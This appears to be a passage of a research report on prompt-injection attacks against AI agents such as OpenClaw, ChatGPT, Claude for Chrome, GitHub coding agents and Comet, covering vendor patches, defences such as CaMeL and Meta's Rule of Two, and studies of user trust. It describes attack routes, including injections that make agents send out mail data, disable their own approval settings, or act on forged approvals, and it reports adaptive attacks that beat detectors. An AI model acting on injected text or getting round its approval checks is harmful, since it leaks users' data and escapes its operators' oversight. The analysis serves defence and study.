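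According to the independent guide, 39.5% of the control pages still used the name Clawdbot, 38.5% used Moltbot and 22.0% used OpenClaw. Strobes, a security company, writes that 78% of exposed installations "remain unpatched weeks after fixes were released". That matches the combined share of the two old names, but a name is only a rough guide to the version. The Clawdbot pages probably lacked the January fix, which came out after the project dropped that name. Some Moltbot pages may have had the fix, since it came out around the time of the second renaming. The names therefore suggest that between 40% and 78% of the visible installations lacked the fix. SecurityScorecard published its results on 9 February, when the fix was less than two weeks old.

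Estimates of how many installations were vulnerable also vary. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that 35.4% had flaws that let an attacker run code, while Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% were vulnerable. The two figures may cover different kinds of flaw. Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) identified about 17,500 installations by their page titles and called all of them vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, although 8.8% already used the name OpenClaw. It also described the flaw as an unprotected download of stored keys, which contradicts the project's advisory.

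The total number of exposed installations is even less certain:

- Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reported SecurityScorecard's higher count on 12 February.
- Claw Times reported almost 500,000 that spring, from a search of Censys data by an executive at Cato Networks.
- CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives 63,070 for 31 March, also from Censys data.
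- ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026), a summary of an Axios article, gives more than 54,000 exposed control panels in Censys data from October.

Two searches of one company's data thus gave totals that differed about eightfold. The choice of total also affects the share of installations that appear exploitable. *ASTELD* (2026) cites more than 15,000 directly exploitable installations out of about 500,000, or about 3%, which is less than a tenth of SecurityScorecard's share.

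CyberDesserts attributes the fall from 135,000 to 63,070 partly to patching and safer settings. This is plausible, but the two counts come from different firms. An agent also disappears from the scan if its owner closes the port (the numbered entry point that the gateway uses) without installing a fix. New users can hide progress, because they add to the total while existing users update.

The scans also miss most of the people the January flaw put at risk. They do not detect a laptop installation that accepts only local connections, but attackers could exploit CVE-2026-25253 there too. Censys found that most of the control pages visible in scans still required a token, but some were open to strangers. MITRE (2026) describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control pages in January and obtained credentials for connected apps.

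Hunt.io points out that each release of OpenClaw's control page loads files with distinctive names, which can reveal the exact version. No one appears to have published a count of OpenClaw versions made this way. The October Censys data does show that about 77,000 of nearly 114,000 exposed installations (68%) of n8n, another tool that people can run themselves, ran critically vulnerable versions. OpenClaw's share could be quite different, but the n8n data shows that many owners can leave a serious flaw unpatched.

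Language may be another obstacle. About half of the installations in the March count were on the Chinese cloud services of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. CyberDesserts argues that detailed security advice had appeared mostly in English and had not reached many of the people running those installations. The large share on Chinese services alone does not prove this, since OpenClaw was also very popular in China.

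### Malicious add-ons survive an update

Updating OpenClaw does not remove malicious skills that are already installed. Skills are add-ons built around written instructions for the agent on how to do a task. People share them on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and an installed skill has broad access to the computer.

The security company Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, skills.sh, as of 5 February. It found at least one security flaw in 36.82% of them and critical flaws in 13.4%, or about 530 skills. These figures combine both marketplaces and include careless work as well as attacks. According to daily.dev's summary, Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads, eight of which were still publicly available.

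A separate audit, *ClawdPwned*, judged 49 of 2,556 skills (1.9%) likely to be malicious. That is the same share as in Snyk's audit if each payload Snyk found came from a different skill. At that rate, someone who installed ten skills at random would have about a 17% chance of getting at least one that was malicious. People don't choose at random, though, and attackers try to offer skills that people want. Oasis reported that researchers had found more than 1,000 malicious skills on ClawHub in February, some posing as cryptocurrency tools.

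Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, says the project responded by screening ClawHub skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and ClawScan, which analyses a skill's code. ClawHub now blocks downloads of skills that these checks flag as malicious, so users get some protection without doing anything.

The screening still misses some malicious skills. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five that ClawHub had not blocked, and OpenClaw banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described malicious skills that included two programs for stealing data from Macs. Skills are difficult to screen because a harmful one may contain no malicious code, only a sentence telling the agent to download something.

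OpenClaw also had a flaw in its installer for plugins, another kind of add-on. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, records that before version 2026.3.31 a failed security scan did not stop the installation. The project fixed this, but an advisory in GitLab's database says that installed plugins "remain trusted" unless they cross a separate boundary, such as a sandbox or an approval rule.

Taking a skill off ClawHub prevents new downloads, but people who already have it need to find out about the removal, delete their copy and change any passwords the agent could access. A vulnerability scanner that checks only OpenClaw's version number would not warn them.

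### The defaults in late 2026

ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw's code and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. One recurring problem was that permissions did not carry over correctly when an agent's request passed through several steps. The project fixed all the actionable issues in version 2026.8.1 and in 2026.7.33 LTS, a long-term support version for people who want fixes without frequent new features. Users still need to install updates after the audit, because on 26 September OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed another high-severity flaw, a missing authorisation check in OpenClaw's Slack component.

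Some protections work without any action by the user, while others depend on settings or judgement:

| Protection | Default | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Local connections only | On for ordinary installations in February; the supplied Docker setup allowed other devices on the network | Check the setting when using Docker, which runs programs in containers |
| Login for connections from elsewhere | Required in February | Choose a strong password or token |
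| Confirmation of a new gateway address | On since 2026.1.29 | Recognise a suspicious address |
| Approval of commands | On in February | Judge each command |
| Screening of ClawHub skills | On | Decide whether to trust a skill that passes |
| Sandbox for untrusted code | Off in August | Turn it on |
| Encryption of stored secrets | None in August | Protect the computer and its backups |

The August entries come from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises a report in The Register. OpenClaw 2.0 made installation easier by postponing complicated settings. This probably attracts less technical users, who are the least likely to go back and turn on a sandbox. Leaving the sandbox off does make the agent more useful at first, because full access to the computer is much of OpenClaw's appeal.

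ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) describes an October test of version 2026.9.3 with the sandbox disabled. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its assigned folder, but refused one request to create a file there. This was one person's test with a small model, so it is weak evidence of how often a stronger model would do the same. OpenClaw's built-in security audit had identified the disabled sandbox as a critical problem before the test began, but it only warned the user and did not turn the sandbox on.

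Companies can restrict OpenClaw with separate software. CyberDesserts describes NemoClaw, a security layer from the chipmaker NVIDIA that puts OpenClaw in a sandbox and controls its network connections. This could contain both malicious skills and flaws in OpenClaw itself, but someone has to install and configure it. Home users who kept adopting OpenClaw after the warnings, whether because they trusted it or because they never saw the warnings, are unlikely to do that.

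## Which fixes reached the root cause

In five of the seven cases, researchers got a close variant of the attack to work after the vendor's first fix.

| Case | Root cause | Main changes | Time from report to fix | Did a close variant work afterwards? | Notice to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | One agent reads strangers' text and private mail, and opens addresses that outsiders can watch | Limits on links, then Lockdown Mode, which is optional | About 7 weeks for ShadowLeak, 81 days for ZombieAgent | Yes | Posts about the safeguards, but no way to check for past leaks |
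| Copilot Studio and Agentforce | An agent reads public forms and can send out customer records | Microsoft: an undescribed patch. Salesforce: trusted addresses, then confirmation of emails | Microsoft: 52 days from discovery. Salesforce: not public | Microsoft: no published test. Salesforce: yes | Microsoft: a CVE a week after the patch. Salesforce: none when PipeLeak became public |
| Claude for Chrome and Dispatch | Both accept commands because they come from claude.ai, whoever sent them | Extension: address check, approval box, list of nine tasks. Dispatch: retirement | Extension: 20 days for the first fix, but the forged click still worked after 47. Dispatch: unfinished after nearly 7 months | Extension: yes. Dispatch: shutdown not complete | No advisory on the forged click by mid-July 2026, and no warning of the flaw on Dispatch's help page |
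| Claude Code's approval prompts | People approve almost everything | Optional sandbox, then a classifier | No single report | A later attack got past the classifier | Published error rates |
| Coding agents on GitHub | Strangers' text reaches an agent on the machine that holds the keys | Blocked commands and files, fewer powers, limits on who can start the agent | 4 days to about 3 months | Yes, several times | None for Guan's reports by April 2026, CVEs for some later flaws |
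| MCP | Software runs whatever command its configuration contains | Documentation only | 9 days to the first edit | The reported behaviour remains | Guidance for developers |
| OpenClaw | The control page sent its token to an address in a link, and the gateway trusted local connections | Confirmation of new addresses | About 51 hours | Yes, through local connections | Advisory and CVE within about a week |

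The table supports the complaint that vendors treat symptoms, but mainly for their first fixes. Lockdown Mode and the retirement of Dispatch came later, and neither depends on recognising the attacker's wording.

A narrow patch is still worth having because a vendor can block a known attack route in days, while a new permission model may take months and break customers' work. But a vendor shouldn't treat the patch as a complete fix, as Anthropic did when it marked the report covering the forged click as resolved.

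The speed of a fix is a poor indicator of whether it reached the root cause. OpenClaw's repair was among the fastest in the table but did not change the gateway's trust in local connections. The retirement of Dispatch is the most thorough change and the slowest.

### CoreBreak: tools that ran without the model

Ordinary code can completely fix some of these flaws, including the forged click, the commands to Dispatch and OpenClaw's leaking token. A clear example is CoreBreak, a set of flaws in software for building and running agents from AWS, Google and the web-hosting company Vercel. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented it at the Black Hat conference in August 2026.

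Normally the model names a tool and the inputs for it, and the surrounding software then runs the tool. The vulnerable products did not check that the request had come from the model. The attacker had nobody to persuade, so better training or a classifier on the model's input would have made no difference. trackr.live's *CoreBreak* sets out how the three differed:

- On AWS's service, a logged-in user could write a tool request by hand and place it in the last message.
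- In Google's Agent Development Kit, an attacker who could add events to a session's history could forge the user's approval.
- In Vercel's software, hostile code already inside the sandbox could reach tools outside it by imitating an approved helper program.

Google's flaw made the approval prompt unreliable because an attacker could take an approval for one action and use it for another. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-18236*, the software did not check that the tool belonged to the agent, that it needed approval, or that the approved inputs matched the original request. Claude for Chrome had a similar flaw because it accepted "Yes, proceed" from any script on claude.ai.

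Vercel released its fixes on 10 July and Google on 16 July. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that by 31 July AWS's servers were rejecting tool requests that a caller puts in the final message. Customers did not need to install anything. trackr.live found no public evidence of real attacks.

AWS did not change Strands, its open-source kit for building agents. The Python version still runs a tool request it finds in the last message, which is useful for resuming a paused task. AWS documents that Strands trusts its message history and makes developers responsible for keeping outsiders' messages out. Anthropic took a similar position on MCP. Both approaches require every developer to write the check correctly. Even a developer who tries may fail, because deleting one forged request can expose another underneath it.

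### Code flaws get narrow patches too

A vendor's first fix may be incomplete even when a complete fix is possible. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) described a flaw in a function that installs software packages for an agent. The function checked package names against an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, so an attacker could redirect the installation to their own server. AWS released a fix, but five weeks later AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) reported that crafted package names could still make the same function run commands in the sandbox.

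The outcome was better for another pair of AWS flaws. A Strands tool asked the operator to approve each system command, but the model could set an option that skipped this approval, so an injected instruction could get the model to turn off the check. AWS fixed this in early August, according to its *CVE-2026-18733* (2026). Within 22 days it had to announce a similar bypass in a related tool that runs Python code. The Python tool now reads the option only from a setting on the operator's machine, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026). The model can no longer supply the option in a request, so rewording the injection does not help.

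Microsoft had already made the same mistake. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) describes how an injection could make GitHub Copilot edit its own settings file and turn off approval for everything it did afterwards. Microsoft patched this in August 2025 by requiring the user to make the change. AWS fixed its version of the flaw a year later, one tool at a time.

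### Comet: when the model has to decide

Checking the sender will not stop an attack that arrives in an email the user asked the agent to read. The flaws in ChatGPT, Agentforce, the GitHub agents and Comet all depended partly on the model following instructions in the content it read. Comet is a browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI search company Perplexity. In 2025 the browser maker Brave showed that attackers could steer Comet's agent with text on a web page, and then found that Perplexity's first mitigations were inadequate.

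Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025) reported on another attack that autumn, LayerX's CometJacking, which put instructions in a link. Comet followed them, collected data from the user's Gmail and calendar, and sent it out. Perplexity checked outgoing data, but LayerX got past the check by encoding the data first. Perplexity could use ordinary code to stop links from passing instructions to the agent, but it cannot do the same for web pages because the agent has to read them. Both findings are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about the current browser.

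Bruce Schneier, who writes that blog, argues that there are infinitely many prompt injections and "no way to block them as a class". This is a strong argument against relying on models or filters to catch attacks. Filters can also remove text that people want. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found that most hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub came from projects directing their own agents. But a vendor can limit what an injection can do without recognising it.

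### Why the record overstates failure

Five cases out of seven is not an estimate of how often vendors' fixes fail, because researchers can get a conference talk or a headline from breaking a patch but usually have nothing to publish if it holds. Constantin counted four teams that published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. Published retests in which a vendor's fix held, like Koi's of the Claude extension, are much rarer.

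Selective publication can make fixes seem to fail much more often than they do. The real numbers are unknown, but suppose vendors make 100 fixes and 20 fail. If researchers publish 15 of the failures and 8 of the 80 successes, then 15 of the 23 published results (65%) are failures, more than three times the true rate of 20%.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because skilled criminals who find a way around a fix keep it to themselves, as Maloyan and Namiot point out. The attacks that researchers demonstrate may also differ from those on the open web. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* cites a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 injections, or one in 78,000. People had planted them to cause disruption, manipulate reputations or protect their content from bots, among other reasons.

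The cases are better evidence of why fixes fail than of how often they fail. ZombieAgent worked because the agent's choice of link still carried information, which would be true regardless of how many other fixes had held. The weaknesses on GitHub affect more than one vendor. The same paper cites GitInject, a study that reproduced eleven attacks on live GitHub workflows using models from four AI providers.

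### Tests in which the attacker adapts

Testing many defences at once avoids some of this bias, because the researchers choose the defences before they know which will break. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed texts, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the best ones to write the next. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest.

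Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against the adaptive attacks, the rate was above 90% for most of them:

- Spotlighting marks parts of the text so that the model can tell which to trust. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%.
- MetaSecAlign trains the model on known attacks. The rate rose from 2% to 96%.
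- Four detectors screened text for injections. Attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71%.
- MELON runs the task a second time without the user's request and looks for actions that occur in both runs. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the method and 95% with it.

Human contestants collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

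The test conditions were harsh on the defences. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and their search program had access to each detector's confidence scores, which criminals usually can't get. Most of the defences came from research papers rather than finished products, and the models are now old. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. In Anthropic's browser tests of August 2026, professional attackers succeeded far less often against newer models with layered safeguards.

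The results also affect how much a vendor can show by rerunning the reported attack. A rerun is good evidence that a check in ordinary code works, because the check will reject the same forged sender every time. It shows very little about a retrained model or a new classifier, because the next attacker will use different words.

Maloyan and Namiot reviewed 78 studies, mostly about coding agents and the tools those agents use. They conclude that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against leading defences, and that most of the 18 defences they examined stop fewer than half of sophisticated attacks. Their review adds less independent support than the number of studies suggests, because they ran no new experiments and took their figures for adaptive attacks from Nasr and colleagues.

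The review also miscopies some of these figures, giving 89% for PIGuard instead of 71%, and 78% for Google's detector Model Armor instead of more than 90%. The abstract lists 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, but the introduction lists 31 and 12. The conclusion changes the meaning of "85%+" from the share of attempts that succeed to the share of attacks that beat at least one major platform, which is much easier to achieve. The review is a useful guide to the literature, and its preference for limits built into the system is consistent with the *AutoDojo* results, but its percentages should not carry much weight.

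### Meta's Rule of Two

If some injections will always get through, a designer can plan for a model that has been fooled. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises developers to let an agent have no more than two of three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy material.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

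An email assistant normally has all three. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real accounts, or have a person check any draft addressed to an untrusted recipient. This rule is stricter than just avoiding Willison's "lethal trifecta", as is Microsoft's rule for GitHub workflows.

An agent may change its combination of capabilities partway through a session. In Meta's example, it starts on the open web without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

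For tasks that need all three properties, Meta requires supervision by a person or another reliable check. Human supervision brings back the approval prompt and its problems, and Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning blindly. The rule also depends on the agent correctly identifying untrusted material. It would have done little to protect Dispatch, where the attacker's commands appeared to come from the user. Meta gives no figures for how many tasks an agent can still complete under the rule.

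### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, divides the work between two models so that the one reading strangers' text never decides what to do. In the example of the email assistant that drafts replies to meeting requests, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the mail. It writes a short program that fetches the day's messages, picks out the meeting requests and drafts a reply to each.
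2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns the details the program asks for.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks the developer's policy, which might forbid sending private data to anyone who has no right to see it.

White text in an email could still spoil a draft, but it can't make the program forward confidential messages, because the program has no step that does this and nothing in an email can add one.

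Even with this protection, untrusted text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs. For example, if the program chose which of 37 links to open based on an email's contents, that choice could leak data, as it did in ZombieAgent, unless a policy prevented it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that the guarantee also fails when one agent hands work to another. The researchers asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The first two agents safely treated an instruction hidden in the database as data. But the second put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as the user's words, followed the hidden instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by sending instructions and data between agents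 separately, so that the receiving agent's planner never sees the data.

### What the protection costs in completed tasks

CaMeL's planner has to write its program before it sees any of the material, so it struggles with requests such as "do what the email asks", where the next step depends on what the agent reads. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks and found that CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Their fix for groups of agents reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

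On a separate security test, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the repair cut it to zero. Older models account for most of that improvement. With CaMeL, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without it. A company using GPT-5.5 with CaMeL would therefore complete noticeably fewer tasks and see no benefit in this test. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger ones might succeed. CaMeL's advantage is that its limits apply to attacks nobody has thought of yet.

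Other researchers found much higher costs:

- In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.
- *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks, completed 31.0% of tasks and took 26.6 seconds per run, about six times as long as two rival defences.
- In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policy checks on.

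By contrast, Maloyan and Namiot cite a figure of 77% of tasks solved with provable security. The measurements differ in their models, tasks and software, and in whether the policies were on. Peters-Gill and colleagues left them off, so their figures cover only the effect of separating the two models. All three of the less favourable tests of CaMeL come from papers that propose a competing design, so their writers had little reason to tune it carefully.

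Alternatives to CaMeL suggest that a vendor could sacrifice fewer completed tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97 tasks. The system in *The LLMbda Calculus* completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL by letting the user endorse particular uses of untrusted data. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which enforces limits on tool use outside the model, measured a loss of 8.6 percentage points. Agent-Sentry completed 95.1% of tasks but let through 5.7% of attacks, so it lacks the near-certain protection that makes CaMeL attractive.

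Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to these agents and found that a protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. Attackers could still mislead the model that reads the screen, for example with a fake cookie banner or altered pixels. These attacks left the agent's plan intact but made it act on a false description of the screen.

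### Who had adopted these designs by late 2026

Around May 2026, Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reported that no mainstream software for running agents had adopted CaMeL or Dual LLM, the earlier design by Willison that CaMeL builds on. Microsoft has since come closest to adopting such a design. On 20 May, its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that the company had added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and the labels stay with the content through every tool the agent uses.

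FIDES protects only agents whose developers build with it, and its inclusion in the toolkit doesn't mean that Copilot uses it. It may also require many more tokens for some purposes. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, an experimental version of FIDES for screen-operating agents completed about as many tasks as CaMeL but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, because it consulted the planner again at every step.

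Finished products have mostly adopted simpler limits. For people who turn it on, Lockdown Mode largely removes Meta's third property from ChatGPT's web browsing, and Gemini CLI has stricter defaults. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines* describes Anthropic's approach as a mix of sandboxes, virtual machines, network limits and classifiers that varies with the product and its users. No major consumer agent appears to separate planning from reading by default. A plausible reason is the measured drop in completed tasks, which every user would notice.

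Customers still have to do some of the security work. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), OpenAI told companies that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions an agent may take, and that their security teams must verify whom the agent is acting for.

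## Whether fixes restore users' trust

A fix can make an agent safer without making users trust it more, especially if the vendor never tells them about the fix. No published study appears to have measured the same people's trust in an agent before they learned of a security flaw, after they learned of it, and after the vendor fixed it, so nobody can say how much trust a patch restores. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which robots and chatbots made mistakes, and from what people and companies did after flaws were publicised.

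### Trust, reliance and justified trust

Researchers usually treat trust as an attitude. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) quotes a common definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain.

Reliance is behaviour, such as letting an agent send an email that the user hasn't read. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of how people use AI advice, measures reliance and trust separately. It measures reliance by whether participants change their initial decisions after seeing the AI's advice. Participants then learn who was right and rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

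Neither measure shows whether the product deserves trust. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain et al., 2026) cites an argument by Manzini and colleagues that people are justified in trusting an AI assistant only if there is evidence that it is competent and aligned with their values. For a security fix, good evidence would be a test in which attackers who know about the fix still fail.

These three can move in opposite directions. Suppose an employee uses the email assistant from the earlier example at work, and the vendor quietly repairs a leak. The product now justifies more trust, but she trusts it less after reading about the leak in the news. The same month, her employer tells staff to answer routine mail with the assistant, so she relies on it more despite her lower trust. Later the vendor adds a shield icon and live web access. The icon makes her feel safer and trust the product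 more, but the product now justifies less trust because web access gives attackers a new way to get data out.

Restoring trust to its old level is a poor goal if that level was too high. The better goal is what researchers call calibration, where people trust a system about as much as its performance warrants.

### Robots that fail and then apologise

Naderi and colleagues measured the same people repeatedly, as a study of a patch would need to. Thirty students at Virginia Tech built a small wall of foam bricks while a four-legged robot with an arm fetched more. The robot first succeeded and displayed a happy face. Later it was made to fail, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. In another task, the robot counted the remaining bricks, and again it succeeded, then failed and apologised.

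*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of explaining a refusal in a firefighting computer game with 38 players. Halfway through, the robot teammate declined a call for help. Half the players saw only "I'm busy", while the others learned that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. The robot came back 30 seconds later in both versions, and the game continued as before.

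| Experiment | Before failure | After failure | Later | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot fetches bricks, then apologises | 76.5 of 100 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Robot counts bricks, then apologises | 74.2 of 100 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |
| Firefighting robot explains | 7.95 of 10 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |
| Firefighting robot says only that it is busy | 8.11 of 10 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |

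The 44% figure depends on the starting point. The students rated their trust at 65.3 after reading a short description of the robot but before working with it. Compared with that rating, the apology restored all of the lost trust. A vendor could likewise make a recovery look large or small by measuring it against trust before a launch or during the excitement afterward.

Everyone in the brick study received the apology, so the study can't show how much trust would have returned without one. The firefighting game suggests the amount could be considerable, since players who got no explanation still regained half of their lost trust as the robot went back to helping them.

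The apology restored the students' liking for the robot more than their confidence in its abilities. Ratings of its friendliness and communication recovered to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. This response is sensible, because the apology did nothing to improve the robot, which had yet to show that it could do the job.

Webb and colleagues' result is weaker than the table suggests. Players also filled in a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game, and their scores fell by almost the same amount with the explanation (5.79 points out of 100) as without it (6.35). The robot also had a good reason to give for what it did, an advantage many vendors lack.

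Research on chatbots suggests that users' trust may depend on who corrects a mistake. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which 120 people chatted with a friendly chatbot that made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction then came from the chatbot itself, a web page, or an "expert" chatbot. All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally well, but people rated the original chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.76 after the web page and 4.79 after the expert.

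Outside researchers found most of the flaws in the seven cases. If the chatbot result also applied to agents, a vendor would keep more trust by announcing a flaw before the researcher did. But Sen and Lee measured trustworthiness only after the correction, so they could compare the groups but not measure how much trust anyone lost.

A patch is more like what researchers call a model update, in which the system shows that it has improved. Bappy and colleagues cite a study by Pareek and colleagues in which such updates repaired trust better than the other strategies tested. Sen and Lee also cite evidence that updates can raise trust above its starting level. These findings are encouraging for vendors, but the effect depends on people being able to see the improvement.

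### Incompetence, dishonesty and broken promises

People judge a failure partly by what they think caused it. A competence failure suggests that the system or its maker could not do the job, while an integrity failure suggests dishonesty or a lack of concern for the user. Sebo and colleagues, as cited by Webb and colleagues, found that an apology can help after a competence failure. Bai and Chen compared several explanations for a robot's departure from instructions and found that blaming outside factors was the most effective and admitting an integrity problem the least.

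Users would probably see a successful prompt injection as a failure of competence, and blame the outside attacker as well as the vendor. If the vendor concealed it, they could also see a failure of integrity, which no patch would repair. Users of the GitHub agents might forgive Anthropic, Google and GitHub for leaking keys, but still object that all three paid for the report of the flaw and published no warning. They could object even if a company sincerely considered a warning unnecessary, because they can only judge its honesty from the outside.

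*AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, finds some support for responding with explanations, but no full consensus. It cites a study in which explanations were particularly good at repairing a system's perceived integrity.

Experiments with robots have produced contradictory results about denial. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) estimated people's trust from whether they let a robot make deliveries alone or took control of it. Long explanations repaired trust best after a failure, but denial was best at preventing its loss. In an experiment with repeated failures described in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), denials were consistently the least effective response. After three failures, no response fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity.

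Denial may work while people are unsure what happened and fail as evidence accumulates, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to confirm this. Vendors usually face strong evidence, because security researchers publish demonstrations that others can check.

Trust also depends on whether recurring failures are the same or different. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed in three of them. Some saw the same failure three times, while others saw the robot freeze, misplace a piece and fail to grip one. The varied failures reduced trust more, probably because people could not learn what to expect. Robots that acknowledged their failures received higher ratings than those that did not.

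It is hard to say which group ChatGPT's users resemble. ChatGPT leaked data through links, then through domain-name lookups, then through previews. A security engineer would see three different flaws, but a customer might see only that the product keeps leaking data. Going by the experiment, the customer would lose less trust than the engineer, even though the customer's conclusion is arguably more worrying.

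Tabatabaei and colleagues cite work by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell further when a robot promised to improve and failed again than when it had said nothing. Customers may likewise take a vendor's announcement of a fix as a promise that the problem is over. In five of the seven cases, researchers got a close variant of the attack to work after the first fix, so vendors would be wise to state exactly what a fix covers. "We have blocked this route, and others may exist" is less comforting than "fixed", but it remains true if someone later finds a bypass.

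### Why a patch differs from an apology

A person waiting for a robot to bring a brick can tell when it fails, but a victim of ShadowLeak would probably have noticed nothing. Users can't lose trust because of a failure they don't notice, or regain it because of a fix they don't hear about.

Even users who hear about a fix cannot easily check that it works. In the experiments, good performance was evidence of improvement. If a robot delivers the next ten bricks, people have good reason to trust it with the eleventh. Ten weeks without an incident after a patch are much weaker evidence, because it could simply be that nobody has attacked this user. Attackers may be looking for a way around the patch or may have already found one.

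A robot in the experiments apologises for its own mistake within seconds, whereas an agent's user may read a company's statement months later and blame the company, the attacker or the colleague who chose the software. Losing a few seconds in a game is also much less serious than losing medical records, which no patch can make private again. But people may readily forgive a flaw that never affected them, so the experiments could as easily overstate the damage to trust as understate it.

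A better study would survey the same users three times, record what they let the agent do, and test the product's security before and after the fix. It would also need a comparison group that did not hear about the flaw, since trust can change with experience alone. Withholding information about a live flaw from users would be unethical, so researchers would have to use a simulated product.

### What users and developers think they are trusting

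In the largest available experiment on compromised agents, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026, *Are You Sure?*) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as answering email or choosing a job candidate, with agents that an attacker had secretly manipulated. Before starting, 97.0% reported at least moderate trust in AI to do tasks correctly, and 75.9% said they often checked its work. Yet among participants who saw just a general warning at the start, only 8.6% noticed anything unusual.

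Participants who had previously had problems with AI trusted it less than the rest did (3.65 out of 5, compared with 4.30) and reported checking its output more. Those problems may have lowered their trust, but the comparison is between different people, and those who distrust AI may notice more of its mistakes. The problems also may not have involved security.

Smaller interview studies differ on how readily users trust agents. Participants in *PrivWeb* (2025) said that trust in web agents develops slowly, and they lost it when an agent's behaviour did not match its claims. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), a study of agents that would manage people's privacy, found that some participants trusted such agents too much and wanted to delegate too much to them. An agent that controls someone's privacy settings on many accounts would be a valuable target for prompt injection.

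Professional experience doesn't reliably correct this. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 software developers and watched them code with an AI assistant. The developers trusted security-critical code about as much as routine code. None included security requirements in their first prompt, even those who had just explained the relevant risks in the interview. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but the gap between what these developers knew and what they did is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask only for opinions.

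### Why people keep using a flawed product

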